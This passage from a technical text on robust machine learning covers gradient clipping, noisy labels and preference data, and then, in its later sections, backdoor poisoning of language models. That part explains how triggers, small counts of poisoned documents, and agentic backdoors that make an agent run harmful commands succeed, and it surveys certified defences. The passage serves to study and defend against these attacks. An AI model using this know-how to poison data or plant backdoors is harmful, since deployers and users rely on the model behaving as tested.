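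clip(g) = g · min(1, τ/‖g‖).

If we clip each row's gradient before averaging, the result is a robust estimate of the mean gradient. Nobile and Grohs (2026), in *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping*, analysed this estimate for gradients whose length has a moment of order p of at most σᵖ, with p between 1 and 2. Clipping then shifts the mean by at most

σᵖ/τ^(p−1),

because only gradients longer than τ change, and these are rare. In return, the variance of a clipped gradient is at most σᵖτ^(2−p), even if the original variance is infinite. Averaging over the batch divides this variance by n but does not reduce the bias. The two parts of the squared error balance at τ = σn^(1/p), where the typical error is of order

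σ/n^(1−1/p).

This is the best possible order for a mean with p moments. With p = 1.5 and a batch of 512 rows, τ is 64σ and the root-mean-square error is at most 0.18σ. (Nobile and Grohs let the threshold grow from one row of the batch to the next, which gives the same order.)

As with the Huber loss, such a large threshold is unsafe when some of the data are corrupted. If 1% of the gradients are wrong and point the same way, they can shift the average by about 0.64σ.

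### Clipping each row or the whole batch

Most training software clips the batch average instead of the individual gradients. This limits the length of the step, but one row can still determine its direction. Suppose that a batch has three good gradients and one bad one, and that τ = 1:

| Row | Gradient | After clipping each row |
|---|---|---|
| Good | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Good | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) |
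| Good | (0.8, −0.6) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Bad | (−100, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Average | (−24.35, 0) | (0.4, 0) |

The good rows alone have an average of (0.87, 0). Clipping the batch average turns (−24.35, 0) into (−1, 0), a step of ordinary length in the wrong direction. Clipping each row before averaging gives (0.4, 0), which is too short but points in the right direction. With this method, no row can contribute more than τ/n to the average, whatever its features and label.

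Even if only one row in 1,000 is bad, about 40% of batches of 512 rows contain at least one bad row. But a single bad gradient can reverse the step in a batch that large only if it is hundreds of times longer than the good ones.

When Nobile and Grohs trained AlexNet, an older image classifier, on pictures from 100 classes, clipping each row gave a test accuracy of 64.6%, compared with 58.8% for clipping the batch average and 58.0% for no clipping. Batch clipping had little effect because it changed only 0.13% of the steps. Clipping each row took about 1.3 times as long, but it was still more accurate after equal training time. They had not added any wrong labels, so the benefit came from clipping natural extremes.

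On GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, the extra computing time outweighed the benefit. Nobile and Grohs therefore clipped the average gradient of each group of eight sequences before combining 64 groups into a batch. This adds almost no computing time because the software computes the group gradients anyway. It lowered the final validation loss slightly at all three learning rates they tried, from 3.292 to 3.283 at one of them.

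### Convergence with high probability

For convex losses, the theory of clipped SGD is now nearly complete. Liu (2026), in *On the Last-Iterate Convergence of Clipped Gradient Methods*, assumed that the gradient noise, the difference between a stochastic gradient and the true one, has a finite moment of order p. After T steps, the excess risk is of order

σD · (log(1/δ)/T)^(1−1/p)

except with probability δ, plus terms that shrink at least as fast. Here D is the distance from the starting parameters to the best ones. If the loss is also strongly convex, the exponent doubles. At p = 1.5, going from δ = 0.1 to δ = 0.001 multiplies the bound by only 1.4. For SGD without clipping, the error must grow as a power of 1/δ.

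Liu's bound applies to the parameters at the last step, which are the ones people normally use. The best earlier bounds applied to an average of the parameters over the whole run. For p = 2, the clipping threshold is of order σ√(T/log(1/δ)), the same as in adaptive Huber regression but with the number of steps T in place of the number of rows. Nobile and Grohs point out that in practice people use small constant thresholds, which the theory does not cover well.

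For nonconvex losses, the theory guarantees only a small gradient. Nobile and Grohs proved that clipping each row achieves this on average over runs with the fewest possible rows, up to constants. Guaranteeing it with probability at least 1 − δ increases the number of rows only by logarithmic factors. Halving the gradient's size takes 16 times as many rows at p = 2 and 32 times as many at p = 1.5.

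Clipping is not always necessary. In *High-Probability Guarantees for SGD under β-Heavy-Tailed Gradient Noise*, Tong, Ikeda and Kawasumi (2026) studied noise that has all its moments but much heavier tails than a normal distribution, such as lognormal noise. Without clipping, their bound on the squared gradient still grows more slowly than any power of 1/δ. For one class of lognormal noise, the bound contains the factor exp(2√log(T/δ)). With T = 100,000 steps, this factor is about 1,700 at δ = 0.1, but it only triples when δ falls to 0.001. How much clipping helps therefore depends on how heavy the tails of the gradient noise are in real networks.

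### Gradient noise in language models

Evidence that language models have heavy-tailed gradient noise goes back to *Why are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?* (2019), which compared BERT, a language model built on the attention mechanism, with ResNet, an image network. To separate the effects of architecture and data, the experiment trained both networks on Wikipedia text and on artificial data drawn from a normal distribution. BERT's noise was heavy-tailed on both datasets, while ResNet's was heavy-tailed only on Wikipedia. So either the architecture or the data can cause heavy tails on its own.

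Two recent papers give evidence that the noise is not normal. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (Yu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) found heavier tails than normal in randomly chosen coordinates of a small GPT-2 model at the start of training. *Free Heavy-Tailed Lunch for Muon* (2026) gives indirect evidence from a model with 70 million parameters. Its theory predicts that performance improves as an optimiser setting rises to p/(p − 1) and may then level off. Performance levelled off when the setting reached about 3, which suggests p = 1.5.

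Researchers still disagree about the exact shape of the gradients' tail. Tong and colleagues cite work that supports distributions with infinite variance and work that rejects power-law tails. They also note that gradients are bounded when the training set is finite and the parameters are fixed, so every moment is finite. The practical question is how large the rare gradients are compared with typical ones.

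The optimiser Adam divides each coordinate of the step by a running estimate of the gradient's size there, and it usually trains language models much better than SGD. This advantage is weak evidence that gradient noise is heavy-tailed, although many researchers took it as further support. *Linear attention is (maybe) all you need (to understand transformer optimization)* (2023) describes an experiment in which Adam kept its advantage when every step used the whole training set, so there was no gradient noise. Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, found that well-tuned SGD with momentum can perform about as well as Adam when batches are small, which is when the noise is largest.

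Token frequencies are a better-established source of imbalance. In a corpus of 10 billion tokens, *Same Architecture, Different Capacity* (2026) found that 30 token types make up a third of the text, while the rarest third is spread over 49,059 types. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) showed that gradient descent learns rare words more slowly than frequent ones. This imbalance may not fully explain Adam's advantage either, since *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam–SGD Gap* (2026) found the same gap without a heavy-tailed vocabulary. But the slower learning of rare words does mean that many tokens with a high loss are correct but rare, so a method that discards high-loss tokens removes what the model has yet to learn.

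### Loss spikes and removed data

A loss spike is a sudden jump in the training loss, and it is natural to suspect that a bad batch caused it. *COPUS* (2026) recounts that engineers saw about 20 spikes when Google trained its PaLM model. Each time, they went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps earlier and skipped the batch that had triggered the spike.

Bad data causes some spikes. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two early ones to sequences with very little variety, such as a single token repeated throughout. But *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports spikes that could not be traced to any particular data and did not occur in networks with fewer than ten layers.

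Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, tested whether removing data prevents loss spikes in small language models, all trained with batch clipping. Skipping the triggering batches and restoring the optimiser's earlier state only postponed the spikes. Ignoring the 0.2% of tokens with the highest loss removed the visible spikes, but the model learned less well. Changing the network's normalisation layers greatly reduced the spikes without removing any data. Chen and colleagues also studied a slower failure, in which the loss rises late in training and never recovers. They traced it to rounding errors in the output layer and prevented it by computing that layer at higher precision.

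The most detailed recent account of a large run is *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open language models. The largest has 375 billion parameters and took 450,000 steps to pretrain. Batch clipping changed 1.5% of the steps in the first phase and 0.5% in the second, but it did not prevent spikes. Engineers rolled the run back 40 times, 35 of them after a spike. The length of the gradient was not useful for predicting a spike until the last ten steps before it.

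Five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked at that step or within a few steps of it. The run passed this point only after engineers returned it to step 196,000, and new spikes appeared a few hundred steps later. This suggests that the model's state mattered as well as the data. Many spikes need no remedy. *BioMatrix* (2026) reports that the loss recovered within a few steps each time, and that validation loss was about the same before and after.

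The K2-Horizon team also left many known errors in the training data. The models learned from about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text, and the team did not check most of the mathematical solutions or run the generated code. They reasoned that every token is a label for the text before it, so "2 + 2 = 5" is one wrong label in a document with thousands of correct ones. They removed only defects that spoil many tokens at once, such as endless repetition or text that breaks off.

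This reasoning is sound if the errors vary between documents, because the correct answer is then still the most common one. It fails if the program that wrote the text makes the same mistake every time, since the model will learn that mistake as a fact. It also does not cover documents that someone planted on purpose.

### How a network fits wrong labels

A model that interpolates the training data fits every row exactly, so every residual is zero, even on rows with wrong labels. The absolute loss, the Huber loss and any bounded loss with a minimum of zero are then at their minimum, and so is a trimmed mean or median-of-means of the losses. Methods that examine gradients, such as Sever, can't detect the wrong labels either, because every gradient is zero. A robust loss can therefore change how training proceeds and still produce a model that fits the wrong labels.

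A small linear model shows this exactly. Ten rows should all have the label 1, but one has the wrong label −1. The prediction for row i is b + √0.1 · cᵢ, where b is a weight that all the rows share and cᵢ is a weight that only row i uses. The private weights stand in for a large network's ability to memorise single rows. For a new row, the model predicts b. We start with all weights at zero and follow gradient descent in very small steps on the sum of the losses, with time equal to the number of steps multiplied by the step size:

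| Time | Squared loss: b | Squared loss: wrong row | Absolute loss: b | Absolute loss: wrong row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.93 | 0.43 |
| End | 0.79 | −1 | 0.79 | −1 |

The shared weight changes quickly because all ten rows contribute to its gradient, while the private weights change slowly. At time 1, both models still predict a positive number for the mislabelled row, and the absolute loss has brought b close to the correct value of 1. If training continues, both models fit the wrong label. They end with the same weights because gradient descent from zero only adds multiples of the rows' features to the weights, and only one set of weights of this form fits all ten labels.

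The choice of loss may change a nonlinear network's final weights, but a network that fits every row has still learned the wrong labels. The harm depends on how much a memorised wrong label changes predictions on other rows. In the example, the model predicts 0.79 instead of 1 for new rows, and −1 for an exact copy of the mislabelled row.

Interpolation matters most when a network sees the same rows many times, as in fine-tuning on a small data set, because a network that sees each row only once has much less opportunity to memorise it.

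### Training with noisy labels

**Early stopping** ends training before the network memorises individual rows. In the example, stopping training on the absolute loss at time 1 reduces the error in b from 0.21 to 0.02. Practitioners usually choose the stopping time by monitoring the error on held-out rows. If the held-out labels flip at random, all with the same probability below one half, the best model still has the lowest expected error, as it does in training with the 0–1 loss. If they contain the same systematic errors as the training labels, the held-out error will be lower for a model that has learned those errors.

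**Bounded classification losses** reduce the influence of rows whose labels the network gives a very low probability. Classifiers usually minimise the cross-entropy, −log s, where s is the probability that the network gives to the row's label. The gradient of this loss with respect to the label's logit has size 1 − s, which is 0.99 when s = 0.01. With the bounded loss 1 − s, the gradient has size s(1 − s), or about 0.01.

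Suppose that there are K classes and that each label changes, with probability q, to one of the other classes at random. The bounded losses for the K possible labels always add up to K − 1, so if L is the expected loss with clean labels, the expected loss with noisy labels is

(1 − qK/(K − 1)) · L + q.

The same model therefore minimises both, provided that q is below (K − 1)/K. With ten classes, this holds as long as fewer than 90% of the labels are wrong. But the result applies to the expected loss, and a network that memorises its training rows minimises only the average loss over those rows. The bounded loss also slows learning. With 100 classes, an untrained network gives each label a probability of about 0.01, so even correctly labelled rows have almost no effect on training at first.

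**Selection by small loss** trains only on the rows in each batch that have the lowest loss. In the squared-loss example, the residual at time 1 has size 1.63 on the wrong row and 0.18 on the good rows, so the method would keep the good rows and drop the wrong one. By the end of training all the residuals are zero, and the loss no longer separates good rows from bad. Selection therefore has to begin after the network has learned the general pattern but before it memorises the exceptions. It fails if the wrong labels follow a pattern of their own. For example, if annotators label every husky as a wolf, the network learns this as easily as a correct rule. The method can also discard correct but rare rows, which may be why ignoring high-loss tokens harmed learning in the experiments of Chen and colleagues.

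**Median-of-means training** updates the network only on the median block. With 50,000 rows and 1% wrong labels, there must be more than 1,000 blocks, so each has fewer than 50 rows. The method computes the loss on every block but learns from only one, which wastes most of the computation.

In *Empirical Risk Minimization for Losses without Variance*, Fang, Li and Samorodnitsky (2023) proposed a method based on Catoni's estimator that needs less computation. It weights each row's gradient by the slope of Catoni's function ψ at (loss − average)/T, where the average is a robust estimate over the rows. With Catoni's original ψ, a row whose loss is 10T above the average gets 18% of the weight of a row at the average. The method works with ordinary deep-learning optimisers, and its relative computational overhead does not depend on the number of parameters. They also proved bounds for the model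 with the lowest robust loss when the loss has no finite variance, but in practice the algorithm may find only a local optimum. Once the network fits every row, all the losses are equal, so every row gets the same weight.

### Wrong labels in preference comparisons

Developers often train language models on comparisons, in which an annotator sees two answers to the same question and chooses the better one. A common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). For each pair, it computes a margin m, which measures how much more training has raised the probability of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one. It then minimises the average of

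L(m) = log(1 + e⁻ᵐ).

This is the logistic loss, and a wrong label reverses the sign of m. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that between 5% and 20% of real comparisons have the wrong label.

If every label flips with the same known probability q, a correction called robust DPO removes the resulting bias. It replaces the loss with

((1 − q)L(m) − qL(−m))/(1 − 2q),

whose average over the random flips is exactly L(m). For q = 0.2, this is 1.33L(m) − 0.33L(−m). But the corrected loss has no minimum for a single pair. As m grows, it falls without limit, at a rate of about q/(1 − 2q) per unit of m. A network that can memorise individual pairs can therefore keep lowering it by raising the margin of every label, right or wrong. The correction works only if the network has to treat similar pairs alike, so that right and wrong labels partly cancel.

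*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compares this correction with several alternatives in a careful simulation. Every method was run on the same simulated data sets and tuned on clean validation data. The new method gives less weight to comparisons that look unreliable, and can even reverse their labels. The following table shows how much each method reduced the relative error compared with ordinary DPO:

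| Method | Random flips | Flips that depend on the features |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability weights | 0.251 | 0.141 |
| Logistic model that allows for flips | 0.247 | 0.136 |
| Robust DPO | 0.226 | 0.111 |
| Trimmed logistic loss | 0.222 | 0.106 |

Using any of these methods matters much more than choosing among them. With random flips, the best and worst differ by 0.03, which is small but statistically clear. The trimmed loss, a form of selection by small loss, comes last in both columns. When the flips depend on the features, all four methods help only about half as much. With real annotators there may be no clean validation data for tuning, so the benefit could be smaller still.

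Correcting flipped labels did not improve the estimates. When the flips were easy to recognise, one setting of the new method corrected between 27% and 85% of them and discarded at most 0.05% of the clean comparisons, but its error was the same as at a much lower setting. Correcting labels is therefore useful mainly for producing a corrected data set.

Label flips that follow a rule are a harder test for a language model. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) includes a test in which labels flip according to answer length, so that shorter answers appear better. A model can learn this preference as if it were genuine, and the wrong labels then have a small loss. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) gives proofs for deliberate attacks on log-linear models, which score an answer by a weighted sum of fixed features. A language model learns its features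 as it trains, so these proofs do not directly apply to it.

### Assumptions that fail for networks

The filtered Huber method also relies on fixed features, because it removes rows with unusual features before fitting. In a network, the relevant features are the outputs of its inner layers, which change during training. Corrupted rows affect what the network learns, so by the time someone runs a filter, it may have learned features that make those rows look ordinary.

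Liu's bounds on the excess risk require a convex loss. *Efficient learning with robust gradient descent* (Holland and Ikeda, 2017) also assumes convexity in its bound for a method that estimates each coordinate of the gradient robustly. A neural network's loss is not convex, which leaves only the guarantee of a small gradient, and a poor model can have a small gradient too. This guarantee can also be too loose to be useful on new data. Tong and colleagues' bound on the gradient of the true risk contains a term proportional to (d + log(1/δ))/n, where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of training rows. This ratio exceeds 1 when there are more parameters than rows.

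Sever and the method of Holland and Ikeda need a limit on the variance of the gradients that holds for all the parameters training might reach. Nobile and Grohs similarly assume a single limit on the moments for all parameters. Such limits can fail to hold even for least squares, where a row's gradient grows as the parameters move away from the best fit.

Fazla, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?*, measured the variance for three language models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters. They moved the parameters away from their starting values in random directions and estimated the variance of the gradient at each distance r. It was close to

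G² + B²rᵃ,

with constants G and B, and with a rising from 0.98 for the smallest model to 1.49 for the largest. For the largest model, doubling the distance multiplies the second term by 2.8. Random directions may differ from those that training takes, although Fazla and colleagues adjusted them to move the output layer further, as training does.

They also proved that this growth increases the number of row gradients needed in the worst case. Halving the size of the gradient takes 16 times as many with bounded variance, but 45 times as many with a = 1.49. Larger batches later in training can control the noise. In their experiments, enlarging the batch as the parameters moved away from the start gave a lower validation loss than either small or large fixed batches on the same number of tokens.

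A larger batch does not solve the problem of corrupted data, because it contains the same share of wrong rows. A spectral filter requires an upper bound on the variance of good gradients. If that variance grows during training, a threshold chosen at the start will later remove good rows, and a threshold high enough for the end will let more corruption through at the start.

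## Targeted poisoning and certificates against it

Every guarantee so far limits a model's average error on clean examples. An attacker who poisons the training data may want to cause specific errors rather than raise that average. For example, they may want a spam filter to let through one company's emails. They may also plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as an unusual phrase. A model with a backdoor works normally on almost all clean inputs, so a bound on its average risk can hold even though an attacker can use the trigger to control the model.

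### Why average risk misses a backdoor

If a trigger appears in a fraction p of clean inputs, a backdoor that makes the model wrong on all of them raises the error rate on clean data by at most p. For a trigger found in one clean input in a million, that is 0.0001 percentage points. The earlier bound for ERM with the 0–1 loss allows six percentage points of extra error when 3% of the rows are corrupted, so a model can satisfy it and still fail on every input with the trigger. Likewise, Sever's error rate of 7.34% on the spam data would be the same if its classifier also let through every email containing some phrase that the test emails lacked. The trigger's rarity in clean data offers no protection after deployment, because an attacker can use it as often as they like.

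Experiments confirm that backdoors barely change accuracy on clean images. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compares several classifiers on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Backdoors changed their clean accuracy by at most 1.15 percentage points but worked almost every time. On a similar set of clothing pictures, a linear classifier with 20% of its rows poisoned lost the most accuracy, 3.3 points, and the backdoor still succeeded more than 99% of the time.

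Research on average performance can therefore show only part of the damage. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how corrupted text affects a language model's perplexity on clean text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so higher values mean worse predictions. The relative increase in perplexity was roughly proportional to a power of ε.

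In their theory, smooth losses give an excess risk of order ε², because poison moves the parameters by order ε and the risk is flat at its minimum. When data is plentiful, heavy-tailed features with tail exponent q, cut off at the best threshold, give an excess risk of order ε^(2−2/q), the square of the earlier ε^(1−1/k) error for a mean with k moments. If the number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of rows, the excess risk is of order ε^(q/(q+2)). For q = 3, reducing ε tenfold then lowers the excess risk by a factor of only 4, compared with 22 when data is plentiful. In both cases the average harm vanishes as ε goes to zero, although a backdoor may remain.

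### A near-constant number of documents

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, the largest experiment of its kind at the time. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 to 260 billion tokens. The training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents intended to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger. With 250 documents, the trigger raised the perplexity of the output by more than 200 at every model size, when an increase of 50 already meant noticeably worse text. The attack did not succeed with 100 documents.

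The effect was similar but not identical across model sizes. Charts from Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, show that 250 poisoned documents raised perplexity by about 240 in the smallest model and by roughly 400 to 500 in the others. With 500 documents, all four sizes ended between about 355 and 460.

The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.007% of the smallest training set and 0.00016% of the largest, so ε differs by a factor of 43.

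A threat model that gives the attacker a fixed fraction of the data does not capture this. Earlier experiments often assumed a share such as 0.1%, which in the largest run would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of this length. An attack on that scale may look impractical. Error bounds in terms of ε are also falsely reassuring. At ε = 0.00016%, the unavoidable error in a mean is of order σ√ε, or 0.0013σ, and adding clean data makes it smaller still. The bound is correct, but the backdoor remains even when the error in the mean is this small.

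A small regression shows how this can happen. Let t be a feature that equals 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and let the model predict bx + ct. The clean rows all have t = 0, so they determine b but contain no information about c. If the labels of the poisoned rows are all 100 too low, least squares sets c to −100, whether there are a thousand clean rows or a billion. If the model is instead trained on one row at a time, still only the poisoned rows change c. If each one moves c 1% of the remaining distance to −100, c gets about 40% of the way there after 50 poisoned rows and 92% after 250, however many clean rows come in between.

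### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

Adding clean data can make a backdoor stronger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter language model on 5,000 rows poisoned to make it answer in German when a prompt contained a trigger, but it never did. After they added 100,000 clean rows, it answered in German to 72.0% of prompts with the trigger and to none without it. Training for the same number of steps on the poisoned rows alone had no such effect. With the total fixed at 30,000 rows, the backdoor was strongest when 30% of the rows were poisoned and absent when all of them were. In a small handwritten-digit classifier, adding 9,000 clean images raised the backdoor's success rate from 9.8% to 60.5%.

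Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation based on ridge regression. In the poisoned rows, the trigger always appears with the same kind of task, so either could account for the behaviour. Suppose 100 poisoned rows have the label 1, a task feature of 1 and a weaker trigger feature of 0.2, and the penalty is the sum of the squared coefficients. Nearly all of the prediction then comes from the task feature, and on a different task the trigger adds only 0.04 to the prediction. Adding 100 clean rows with the same task feature, no trigger and the label 0 raises the trigger's contribution to 0.67, and adding 1,000 raises it to 0.78.

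So the harm from poisoning does not always increase with ε, and someone who tests a suspicious data set by training on it alone may wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

### Limits and later findings

In the 2025 study, the planted behaviour was simple and low-stakes, and the models had at most 13 billion parameters. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor survives realistic post-training, the later stages that turn a language model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch languages.

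Fine-tuning experiments give more evidence that the number of poisoned rows matters. Souly and colleagues found that increasing the clean rows from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how well a fixed number of poisoned rows worked. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) likewise found in 161 fine-tuning runs that success depended on the number of poisoned rows and not on their share, although no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned rows.

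More harmful behaviour may require poisoning many more pretraining documents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that made an AI agent run a harmful command on the user's computer. They poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion pretraining tokens, or about 500,000 documents, and the backdoor survived later training that used only clean data. With one type of trigger, at least one of 32 attempts succeeded on 13.1% of prompts for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% for 1.7 billion and 92.7% for 4 billion.

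With another type of trigger, the attack's success rate on the largest model was only 10.5%, and it fell to 1.4% in a single run with 2,500 documents. The effect was much weaker than in the 2025 study, which used a tenth as many documents. Standard benchmarks again did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned models with 4 billion parameters scored 58.5%, compared with 58.3% for a model without poison.

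Getting documents into a training set is also harder than these experiments assume. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) simulated how text that outsiders add to web pages passes through the usual extraction and filtering. It estimated that the added text would reach the final training data from only about 0.13% of crawled pages, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. Rewriting the data with a language model, as some developers do, removed gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims.

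Graf and colleagues found that fine-tuning on clean data erased more of the poison's effect in larger models. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of a planted preference for one company over another, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend. The two groups planted different behaviours and measured success differently, so it remains unclear whether larger models are generally more vulnerable.

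### Certificates by partition and vote

A certificate is a proof that a given prediction would be the same under any change of up to a stated number of training rows. Because it counts rows, it suits attacks that need a fixed number of them. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, construct one by voting:

1. Assign each training row to one of k groups by a fixed rule that depends only on the row's own content.
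2. Train a separate model on each group, with the random seed and the order of the rows fixed.
3. For a new input, let every model vote for a label, and return the label with the most votes.

The rule in step 1 must not depend on a row's position in the file. Otherwise, inserting one row at the top would move many others and could change every model. If the rule depends only on the row's content, inserting or deleting a row affects only one model.

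For example, suppose 250 models vote and the two leading labels get 160 and 60 votes. In the worst case, each inserted or deleted row turns a vote for the leader into a vote for the runner-up, narrowing the gap of 100 by two. After 49 such rows the vote is 111 to 109, so the answer does not change. A fiftieth row could produce a tie at 110, and the answer would then depend on the tie-breaking rule. The remaining 30 votes do not affect the certificate, because even a label with all 30 would need at least 65 rows to catch up with the leader.

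Replacing a row counts as two changes, since it deletes a row from one group and may insert one into another. The certificate in the example therefore covers 24 replaced rows. Strong contamination allows this kind of replacement.

The certificate can be calculated from data that is already poisoned. If an attacker has inserted up to 49 rows, removing them could not change the answer, so the answer must be the one the original data would have given. The certificate also covers inputs with a trigger if, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out, the trigger does not cause models trained on unpoisoned data to give wrong answers.

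### The price in accuracy and computation

With k models the gap cannot exceed k votes, so no certificate can cover more than k/2 rows. Using more models raises this limit but leaves less training data for each one. Levine and Feizi measured the trade-off on CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark with 50,000 training photos in ten classes. In the following table, the number of certified rows is the largest attack size at which at least half of the test images have a correct and certified prediction. The training time is the total on one graphics processor.

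| Models | Photos per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Certified rows | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 | 75 minutes |
| 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 | 145 minutes |
| 1,000 | 50 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none | 300 minutes |

Going from 50 to 250 models lowers both the number of certified rows and the accuracy, because the weaker models disagree more often. The best result, nine rows, is only 0.018% of the training data. Training takes less compute than the number of models suggests, since each model is trained on few photos, but every prediction requires running all of them. On MNIST's handwritten digits, which are much easier, 3,000 models trained on 20 images each certify 509 rows at 93.36% accuracy.

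Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) refined the method in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*. On CIFAR-10, their version increased the share of test images with a certificate by up to 3.87 percentage points without reducing clean accuracy.

Much larger certificates are possible if only labels can be wrong. All the models can then share features learned from all the photos without their labels, and each model needs only the labels in its own group. Levine and Feizi used this method with 1,000 models to certify against 392 wrong labels on CIFAR-10, with 89.02% accuracy. An attacker who can also alter the photos could corrupt the shared features and so affect every vote.

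The vote count pessimistically assumes that a single wrong label can turn a model's vote into whatever the attacker wants. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many wrong labels each model can withstand. On CIFAR-10, this certified ten models against 219 wrong labels for half of the correctly classified images, but 1,000 models of the same type against only 173, so splitting the data into many groups is not always best. Both numbers are lower than Levine and Feizi's 392, which came from different classifiers.

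Mohgaonkar and colleagues could certify some predictions against up to 1,000 wrong labels, or 2% of the training data, without splitting the data. A simple vote among 1,000 models can certify against at most 500. Their calculations treat the networks as infinitely wide, which makes the networks equivalent to simpler models called kernel methods. The certificates are therefore approximate for real networks.

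### Certificates for language models

Certifying generated text is harder because changing one token can change all the later ones. The models therefore have to vote on each token before any of them generates the next, or vote on whole phrases. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) distinguishes between proving that no token can change and proving that a particular harmful output cannot appear. The second guarantee is often more useful because many changes of wording are harmless.

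One test of the second guarantee used an agent that has to choose the right software tool. The agent combined 500 copies of a language model with 1 billion parameters, and 50,000 fine-tuning examples were divided among them. For the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent call a different tool, which is nearly the largest certificate possible with 500 models. The agent chose correctly 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. On a single graphics processor, an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made answers about six times faster but reduced the accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163 examples.

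These certificates cover only the fine-tuning data. All 500 models start from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor planted in pretraining could affect every vote.

Extending the method to pretraining would greatly reduce accuracy. Certifying an answer against 250 inserted documents, whatever the tie-breaking rule, would require at least 501 models, even if they all voted the same way. If these models shared the 260 billion tokens of the largest run in the 2025 study, each would get about 520 million. At that study's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, this is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters, 500 times smaller than the original.

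### Bounding every model that training could produce

Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, certify a single model trained by gradient descent, without voting. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) describes an earlier version that covers SGD and Adam and allows for an attacker who changes a limited number of rows in any way.

In its simplest version, the method keeps a lower and an upper limit for each parameter. At every training step, it calculates how far any allowed change to the data could move the gradient, and adjusts the limits to include every value each parameter could have. If all parameter settings within the final limits lead to the same prediction for an input, no allowed change to the data could have altered that prediction.

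The limits tend to widen as training continues. If a poisoned row can contain anything, we have to clip each row's gradient, since otherwise one row could move a parameter any distance. Suppose we clip gradients to length 1 and use batches of 512 rows and a step size of 0.1. Replacing one row in a batch can then move a parameter by up to 0.0004. If every batch may contain such a row, simply adding up these movements gives a bound of 4 after 10,000 steps, which is far too wide to be useful for most networks.

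Sosnin and colleagues therefore also use tighter bounds based on integer programming. But according to Mohgaonkar and colleagues, the existing bounds become uninformative within a few training steps, especially with more than two classes, and researchers have tested them only on small networks. Voting methods are less elegant, but they currently work with much larger models.

### Average error or one unchanged answer

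A bound on average risk and a certificate protect against different failures:

| | Bound on average risk | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Expected loss on a fresh clean row | Any change in the answer to one input |
| Corruption it allows | A fraction ε of the rows | A fixed number of rows |
| Assumptions about the clean data | Usually limits on moments or tails | None |
| Can it fail by chance? | Yes, with probability δ | No, for the voting method above |

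For a developer who wants good overall accuracy despite scattered errors, the bound on average risk is more useful. If 1% of 50,000 rows are corrupted, there are 500 bad rows, far more than the CIFAR-10 certificates for whole rows can cover. Sever can still limit the average damage if its assumptions hold. But a bank that uses a model to approve a large payment needs to know whether poisoned data could have changed that particular decision, which a bound on average risk does not show.

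Certificates for many inputs also limit the average error. If at least half of the test images have correct predictions certified against nine corrupted rows, no attack with nine rows can push accuracy on the test set below 50%. The true accuracy under attack may be much higher, because the attacker might need a different set of nine rows for each image. A low average error, however, does not guarantee that any particular prediction is safe.

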